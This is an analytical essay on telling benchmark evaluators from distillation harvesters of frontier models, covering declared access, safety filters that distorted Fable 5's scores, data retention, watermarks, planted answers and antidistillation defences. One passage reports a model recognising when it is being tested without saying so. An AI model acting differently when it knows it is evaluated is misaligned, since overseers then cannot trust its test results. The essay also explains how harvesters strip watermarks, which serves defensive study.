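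Both companies therefore accepted that rivals may test each other's models. They disagreed about what OpenAI had been doing, and the facts they made public don't show who was right. Comparing two models on the same safety prompts is evaluation by any ordinary definition, even if the results lead to changes in one of them, but writing software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is not benchmarking. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* describes Anthropic's terms as prohibiting both reverse engineering and the development of competing products. The second ban, read strictly, could cover both the safety comparisons and the coding.

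On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. They had done most of that work before the cut-off, so the results don't show whether Anthropic kept its promise afterwards. Nulty also didn't specify what a declaration would contain, such as which tests counted as benchmarking and how many requests OpenAI could make. If the companies had agreed on these limits in advance, they could at least have argued about whether OpenAI had exceeded them.

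### Impostors and outsiders

Harvesters could apply for declared access too. If a provider issued 200 declared keys, each limited to 10,000 requests, and ten went to harvesters, those ten keys could yield 100,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly collected about that many in three hours in July. That is a tolerable loss for a general-purpose model, but it could be enough to copy a narrow skill.

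The provider could give new groups small budgets and raise a group's budget once it has published results from earlier runs. This would slow impostors down but not exclude them, since they can publish genuine scores too. The provider also has to stop one party from applying under many names, which requires the same payment records and timing evidence it uses to link undeclared accounts.

Strict identity checks would exclude some honest evaluators, such as a student with no institution to vouch for them. As a compromise, the provider could let anyone with a valid payment card declare an evaluation of up to a few thousand requests, and check identity only for larger runs. This still wouldn't help a group in a country where the provider doesn't sell access, but the group could give its questions to a testing organisation elsewhere if it is willing to share them.

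Evaluators who don't register face another risk, which grows as more of their peers register. Suppose no harvester registers. If 30% of honest evaluators do, harvesters are only about 1.4 times (1 / 0.7) as likely as honest evaluators to be unregistered, so being unregistered is very weak evidence of harvesting. If 95% of honest evaluators register, the ratio rises to 20. The remaining 5% would then look suspicious, and they would probably include many of the small and foreign groups that couldn't register.

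### When the provider knows it is being tested

A declared key shows the provider which requests will count towards a published score. The provider could serve those requests with a stronger version of the model, more computing time or looser safeguards, and the score would no longer reflect what customers get. A provider can also distort the score without meaning to. If it lifts rate limits for declared runs so that they finish on time, evaluators will see fewer failed requests than customers do.

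Evaluators can check for this by sending a random sample of the same questions from an ordinary account. With 100 questions and a model that gets 90% right, chance alone moves the score by about 3 percentage points in a typical sample. The check would probably reveal a 10-point boost but miss a 2-point one, which matters because labs announce improvements that small. The agreement should explicitly allow such checks, because otherwise the evaluator is spreading a test over several accounts without telling the provider, as distillation campaigns do.

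The provider should also keep the declaration out of the text that the model receives, because a label marking the request as a test could only increase the model's awareness that it is being evaluated or graded. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model already shows significant rates of this awareness and doesn't always mention it in its output.

Special treatment can also lower scores, as Fable 5's hidden safeguard against developing competing models could have done on tests of AI engineering. Anthropic decided within days of the release to stop hiding it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make every such intervention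 visible.

Distillation defences involve the same trade-off. Telling users that a request looked like distillation lets evaluators exclude the affected answer, but it helps harvesters learn which wording to avoid. A provider could give declared evaluators more detail than other users, because their budgets limit how much they can probe.

### What Fable 5's filters did to its scores

Even visible safeguards can distort a score badly. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The API refuses the request and returns a category for the refusal, unless the customer has opted in to the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators handled this:

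| Evaluator | Treatment of blocked questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, with fallback on about 8% of tasks |
| Vals AI, first score | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| Vals AI, second score | Counted refusals as failures | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks by which model did them | 22.8% for Fable 5 alone, 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over |

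GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The two scores are enough to work out roughly how many questions it refused:

```
refusals count as failures:   (1 − r) × a            =  55.56%
Opus 4.8 answers instead:     (1 − r) × a  +  r × b  =  93.18%
```

Here r is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused, a is its accuracy on the rest, and b is Opus 4.8's accuracy on the refused questions. Subtracting the first line from the second gives r × b = 37.62%. Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, since b can't be more than 100%, and it refused at most 44.4%, since a can't be more than 100% either. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

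The higher published score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance, and the lower one mostly reflects how often the filter fired, so neither measures what Fable 5 could do on the whole test. Averages over many subjects hide the problem. Vals AI's overall index, for example, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Filters other than the distillation detector were probably responsible for this, so it may not show how such a detector affects evaluators. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation attempts, although *Claude's Benchmark Problems* omits the last from its list. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports refusals mainly on biology and cybersecurity questions, and Artificial Analysis found that most of its fallbacks were on science questions.

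A small test by the pseudonymous author seconds0 fits this explanation. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on maths, philosophy and econometrics. A distillation filter that reacted to ordinary test questions should have blocked some of those 45 too. The sample is too small to reveal much about a filter that looks for patterns across thousands of requests. Evaluators could settle the question by counting refusals by category, since the API returns a category with each refusal.

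The scores also go out of date when Anthropic changes the filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, so a new run of Fable 5 with fallback could score differently even if Fable 5 itself hadn't changed. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

Providers shouldn't simply turn the filters off for evaluators who declare themselves, because the score would then be for a model that most customers can't use. An evaluator with trusted access could run the test with and without the filters and publish both scores, along with the share of questions blocked and the date.

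### Private questions and the ARC Prize refusal

Many test authors keep their questions secret so that labs can't train on them, but running a test through an API exposes every question to the provider. Declaring the run makes this worse, because the provider then knows which requests contain the secret questions.

ARC Prize calls the puzzles it sends to outside APIs its semi-private set. It requires every provider it tests to sign an agreement not to retain the data, but still assumes that some puzzles may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches for signs that models have seen the old one, such as a narrowing gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. It uses a separate private set for a competition and gives only a few trusted parties access to it.

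With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. In the launch post, Anthropic promised not to train on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

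The two organisations seem to have worked around this. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The page doesn't give the test date or the retention terms. ARC Prize's policy still requires agreements not to retain data, so the most likely explanation is that Anthropic made an exception, though ARC Prize may have made one instead. Fable 5 has no score on the newer ARC-AGI-3, but neither do several other recent models, so the missing score is weak evidence of a continuing dispute. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three.

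Data retention was not a problem for Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the model's features, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified semi-private scores dated 24 July, the day the model was released.

The conflict over Fable 5 is hard to avoid because Anthropic wants to use the stored traffic for much the same purpose as a distillation detector would. It says the data will help it reduce false positives and find attacks that span many requests. A provider that deletes each prompt immediately can't check a week later whether an account is still sending new questions. For a well-known evaluator, a declaration could replace the stored text, because the provider would know who is testing and could enforce a budget by counting requests. ARC Prize makes this fairly easy by running each test once and spending no more than $10,000 on it.

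Anthropic would still have to trust ARC Prize not to train a model on the answers, and ARC Prize would have to trust Anthropic not to train one on the questions, because neither can check. ARC Prize arguably takes the larger risk, since it has little use for a training set, while Anthropic would benefit from a higher score.

### The privacy cost of judging purpose

Retention also affects customers who are neither evaluating nor distilling models. A law firm that drafts contracts with Fable 5 has its text stored for 30 days, even if nobody suspects it of anything. Raschka's discomfort about providers examining customers' queries is therefore a practical concern for far more people than the few a detector flags.

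A provider can intrude less by starting with the methods that reveal least. Counting requests doesn't involve reading them. A program that matches prompts against public tests needs to report only which test it found and how much of it appeared. A classifier that judges purpose has to process the whole prompt, though no person needs to see it. Human review exposes the most, so the provider should reserve it for accounts where the other methods leave real doubt, and should record who looked at what.

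Thirty days may also be too short for some of the best evidence. In the example of 32 accounts that sent fresh problems for weeks, the provider suspended the accounts on day 32, after it would have deleted the first prompts. It could keep hashes of the questions for longer than the text and still tell a repeated test from a stream of new questions. But hashes aren't anonymous, because anyone who has a copy of a document can compute its hash and check whether a particular customer sent it.

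Declared access lets an evaluator choose what to disclose, and the provider then has less need to inspect the prompts for clues. But the disclosure can harm the evaluator. If OpenAI had declared its tests of Claude in 2025, it would have shown a direct competitor which skills it was measuring shortly before a major launch. An independent organisation could hold the detailed plan and tell the provider only the budget and the end date, but the provider would still see each question when it arrived.

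## Finding out later whether answers were used for training

An evaluator scores a model's answers, while a harvester trains another model on them. The most direct evidence of harvesting may therefore be in a model that the customer releases months later. To find such evidence, a provider can hide a statistical pattern in the wording of its answers, plant distinctive answers, or compare the suspect model's behaviour with its own model's. The provider must set up the first two before it sends the answers.

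### Watermarks that a student model picks up

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark that the company announced on 14 August for its future models. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match the key. The campaigns in Anthropic's two reports took place before August, so the harvested answers presumably lack this watermark.

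A student model trained on enough marked text begins to favour the same words in the same contexts. The simplest test for this uses a watermark that divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, with a new division for each context, and makes the teacher choose green tokens more often. A model that has never trained on the marked text should choose green about half the time. If the provider has the suspect model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can run the test in three steps:

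1. Feed marked answers into the suspect model and record which token it rates most likely at each position.
2. Count the green predictions, leaving out repeats of the same context and token.
3. Check whether the green share is further above 50% than chance would explain.

Step 2 leaves out repeats because a model may simply copy a green phrase from the text it has just read, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains.

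Suppose the suspect model chooses green with probability 0.5 + e. To detect this 90% of the time with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the provider needs roughly this many predictions:

```
n ≈ ( (3.09 + 1.28) / 2e )²
```

Chance alone produces a result more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean only 0.1% of the time, and the extra 1.28 raises the detection rate from 50% to 90%. The table assumes that training only on marked text raises the green share to 52%, that mixing in other text reduces the effect in proportion, and that each answer provides 500 usable predictions.

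| Marked share of training data (illustrative) | Green share | Predictions needed | Marked answers needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 12,000 | 24 |
| 50% | 51% | 48,000 | 95 |
| 10% | 50.2% | 1.2 million | 2,400 |
| 1% | 50.02% | 119 million | 240,000 |

Diluting the marked data tenfold multiplies the number of answers the test needs by a hundred. The last column counts answers that the provider feeds into the suspect model. The harvester must also have trained on enough marked answers to shift the student's preferences.

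*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2,000 watermarked answers can be enough to detect that a model was trained on them. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter model write watermarked solutions to 5,000 maths problems, kept 2,352 good ones, and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on them. The chance of an equally strong result without the watermark was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The student's score on GSM8K rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on solutions without a watermark, so the watermark did not spoil the training data.

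Those conditions were very favourable because every training answer carried the mark and the researchers tested the student on the exact answers it had trained on. A provider that deletes traffic after 30 days would no longer have those answers when a rival released its model.

Many labs also keep their weights private. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only about a million tokens of the suspect model's text. The test calculates how training on that text would change a small separate model. It then does the same for the teacher's answers, written once under the real key and once under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider never used. After removing the changes that ordinary models' text also causes, it ranks the keys by how closely their changes match those from the suspect's text. If the suspect wasn't trained on the teacher's answers,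 the real key has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

At that false-positive rate, the test detected 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The new test can still miss a lot of distillation. The three-token version detected over 90% of students when at least 75% of their training answers carried the mark (with a 1% false-positive rate), but it did no better than chance when 10% or less did. Detection also depends on the test questions. In one set of students trained on maths, the test flagged 83% using questions from the same collection, 10% using GSM8K and 4% using code. A provider can use its traffic records to choose suitable questions, because they show which subjects the harvester collected.

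Further training can also hide the watermark. After the students trained on other reasoning text, the text-only test detected 1% of them, even with the easier one-token watermark. A test with access to the weights and the original training answers still detected 82%.

Anthropic acknowledges that a harvester can also remove the mark by having another model completely rewrite every answer. The mark is weaker in code, because code leaves less freedom in the choice of words. This is a serious limitation, since coding is among the skills that harvesters most want.

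A harvester who collects only grades gets almost no text that could carry a watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark the grades instead, so that a student model trained on them develops recognisable patterns in how it solves problems and presents its answers. However, shifting grades to favour those patterns may also change the results of an honest evaluator who uses the provider's model as a judge.

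Watermarking does little harm to ordinary benchmark scores. Sander and colleagues found that their method preserved accuracy on 12 benchmarks. But watermarking can lower scores that depend on repeated sampling, because some watermarks make a model give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. A model that solves each problem 60% of the time should solve 99% of problems within five independent attempts (1 − 0.4⁵), but only 60% if all five attempts are identical. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching randomly between two keys, though they note that their watermark may still affect work that relies on diverse answers. Anthropic uses a different method and reports no practical effect on quality, but the user ratings and side-by-side comparisons it cites don't measure variety between repeated answers.

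### Planted answers

A provider can also plant a more conspicuous signal than a slight preference for certain words. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a distinctive answer pattern that a teacher model uses for one kind of question, here school maths from GSM8K. Each student model trained on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, some to GSM8K questions and the rest to general instructions. The test then counted how many of each student's answers to 100 maths questions showed the pattern.

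| GSM8K answers among the 1,000 | Maths answers with the pattern | General answers with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 50 | 57 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 100 | 78 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 800 | 93 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The detection threshold was 22 answers, so 50 marked examples were easily enough. Planted patterns can evidently survive much more dilution than watermarks can, although 5% of a 1,000-example set is very different from 5% of a large lab's training data. The test needs only ordinary access to the suspect model.

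A planted fact works in a similar way. Suppose a provider gives invented answers to 20 obscure questions, and an unrelated model would match each one by chance 1% of the time. The probability that such a model would match five or more is less than two in a million. But the method works only if the harvester asked those questions and kept the answers, and a harvester who checks answers against a key will probably discard the false ones.

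Planting can easily damage a benchmark score. An evaluator who asks one of the 20 questions gets a wrong answer. An evaluator who runs GSM8K gets the planted pattern throughout, which is harmless only if the final answers stay correct and the scoring program can still find them. A provider should plant patterns in how answers are presented rather than in their facts, and compare public benchmark scores with and without them.

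*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) plants material in answers to waste a harvester's requests, not to detect training later. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a mention of an obsolete topic, such as a historical disease classification, to the answer. Harvesting software that bases its next question on earlier answers then asks about that topic. With 500 requests, this lowered a copied model's agreement with GPT-4.1 by an average of 6.2 percentage points across five medical, financial and legal benchmarks. The topics are real and publicly documented, so finding them in a later model would be only weak evidence that it was trained on the answers.

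Dai and Dong report no false alarms on 8,242 benchmark questions, but their published formula raises the suspicion score as a session continues. With their settings and a budget of 500 requests, any question of at least eight tokens crosses the threshold from the 179th request onwards. They report that heavy legitimate users nearly always scored below the threshold, but the formula implies that a 500-question benchmark run in one session would cross it. The extra sentence wouldn't change a multiple-choice score, but it might lower a score given by a model judge.

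### Comparing the suspect with possible teachers

A provider that planted nothing can still check whether a suspect model behaves as if it had learned from the provider's model. The difficulty is that models resemble one another for many reasons. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get round this by measuring how the suspect has changed since an earlier version. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate for each answer:

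```
gain = average log-probability per token under the suspect
       − average log-probability per token under the earlier version
```

The teacher whose answers have the largest average gain is the most likely source. Subtracting the earlier version's score matters because some models write text that every other model can easily predict.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. For all 19, the true teacher ranked first among four candidates significantly more often than chance. Without the earlier version, the suspect's probabilities alone identified the teacher correctly in 29% of tests for one teacher and in none for the other two.

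Rawat and colleagues' method needs a suitable earlier version of the suspect model and token probabilities, which many providers no longer return. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It counts short sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns, and looks for a possible teacher that uses them at rates unusually close to the suspect's. In a test on 12 public models that descended from students of DeepSeek's R1 and were then trained further, it identified R1 for all 12, on both maths and conversation questions. Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 for only three of the 12 on maths when the earlier version had already been trained on R1's answers.

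A test of twelve models with one shared teacher is small, and Jang and colleagues caution that successive versions of a model, or models linked by distillation, may be too similar to separate. A provider that accuses a lab of copying Claude would need to compare the lab's model with other plausible teachers too, including models that learned from Claude. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also compares a student with possible teachers, using the student's weights and each teacher's API. But it tests the method only on image models, so its accuracy figures are little evidence of how well the method would work on language models.

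The methods fail in different ways. Entries with "probably" are inferences from how the methods work, not test results.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Answers mixed with other data | Answers rewritten | Answers passed through a third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Weights, or about a million tokens of text | Weakens quickly | A complete rewrite removes it | Probably weakens or disappears |
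| Planted pattern | Answers to about 100 questions | Worked at 5% in a small training set | Probably survives only if the structure does | Could point to a lab that never used the API |
| Change in probabilities | Token probabilities and an earlier version | Probably weakens; mixed teachers are untested | Probably points to the rewriting model | Probably points to the third model |
| Writing habits | Text | Probably weakens | Probably points to the rewriting model | May not separate the two teachers |

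### Making answers harder to learn from

Some defences try to make harvested answers useless for training instead of traceable. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic problem that outputs which make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. Evaluators mainly need to know how much these defences change a model's score.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the teacher model chooses each token. The provider uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would most harm a student trained on them, then makes the teacher more likely to choose those tokens. A setting called λ controls the strength of this change, and at zero the teacher answers normally.

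Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report a drop of about 20% in the teacher's accuracy for a drop of about 40% in the student's. An honest evaluator would measure the teacher's lowered accuracy and publish it as the model's ability. The damage can also be obvious. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) shows a model under a related defence, DOGe, starting a simple problem about flowers, switching to Chinese mid-sentence, and then repeating one character endlessly.

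The original tests assumed a harvester who asks each question once and trains on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues found that cleaning up the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With at least twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings they tested. They conclude that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests and questions the harvester has and which API features are available. They add that *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark study of similar defences, also tested only harvesters who ask each question once, though it acknowledges that more capable harvesters could weaken the defences.

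Extra requests help a harvester more than an evaluator, because an evaluator can't retry only the failures without inflating the score. Antidistillation sampling could therefore do lasting damage to a benchmark result while costing a persistent harvester little more than extra API fees.

In the earlier example, 750 of the 1,299 flagged accounts belong to evaluators. If a provider altered answers only for flagged accounts, these evaluators would all receive weakened answers without knowing it, which would do more harm than blocking them openly.

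A provider can also remove the written reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model, and return only the answer. If it removes the reasoning after the model has finished, the final answer and any score based on it stay the same, but the evaluator can no longer see why the model failed.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite the reasoning instead, either to make it less useful for training or to leave a signature in a student model trained on it. Scores based on the final answer could still be valid, but an evaluator studying the reasoning would not see the model's original wording.

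*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) aims to avoid any loss of quality. Its method leaves the probability of each answer unchanged for any single user but links the random choices made for different accounts. A distillation campaign that spreads its requests over many accounts therefore gets less varied training data than it would from independent answers.

A benchmark run from one account should score the same as before. A team that runs a test once from each of several accounts would still get the right score on average, but with less precision than it expects. If every pair of runs has a correlation of r, then m runs are worth only

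```
m / ( 1 + (m − 1) × r )
```

independent ones. Five runs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. The team would also see unusually similar scores and might conclude that the model is more consistent than it is. A provider that uses this defence should tell evaluators to make all their repeats from one account.

### What a match leaves open

Evidence from a released model comes too late to prevent the harm, because the harvester already has the answers and a working student model. If the lab has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A provider can use the evidence to support a lawsuit or a public accusation, or to decide whether to sell to that lab again, but it still needs traffic evidence to stop a campaign in progress.

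A match also doesn't identify the account that collected the answers, because Claude's watermark contains no information about users. Giving each account its own key would be of limited help. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February announcement each supplied on average only 0.004% of the collected answers, which is far too little for the watermark tests described above. Testing 24,000 keys at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also produce about 24 accidental matches.

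A match also doesn't prove that the lab harvested answers from Claude. People post Claude's answers on websites, in code and in public datasets, and a lab that trains on text from the web will pick some of them up. Honest evaluators add to this public supply when they publish full transcripts so that others can check their scores. A rival could train on those transcripts without sending Claude a request. As the SenseTime case suggests, a lab can also buy conversations that other customers collected.

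A few web pages of marked text are unlikely to leave a strong watermark throughout a model's maths answers, though a large public dataset could. The provider should test models from other labs that trained on similar web text but are not under suspicion. If those models show the same trace, the trace is weak evidence of harvesting.

A provider can connect a lab's model to specific accounts more strongly by planting a different harmless pattern in the answers it sends to each group of linked accounts. If a pattern that only one group received later appears in the model, the answers probably came from that group. This evidence is more convincing if the provider records the patterns with an independent party before the model comes out, so that it can't pick a coincidence afterwards. Even then, if the group belongs to a relay, the lab may have bought the answers from the relay instead of requesting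 them itself.

A negative result doesn't clear a lab either. A company might store its benchmark answers, decide a year later to train on them, and include 2,500 in a training set of a million. A watermark would almost certainly go undetected at 0.25% of the data. The provider would have no useful evidence from the traffic, because it really was an evaluation, and probably none from the model.
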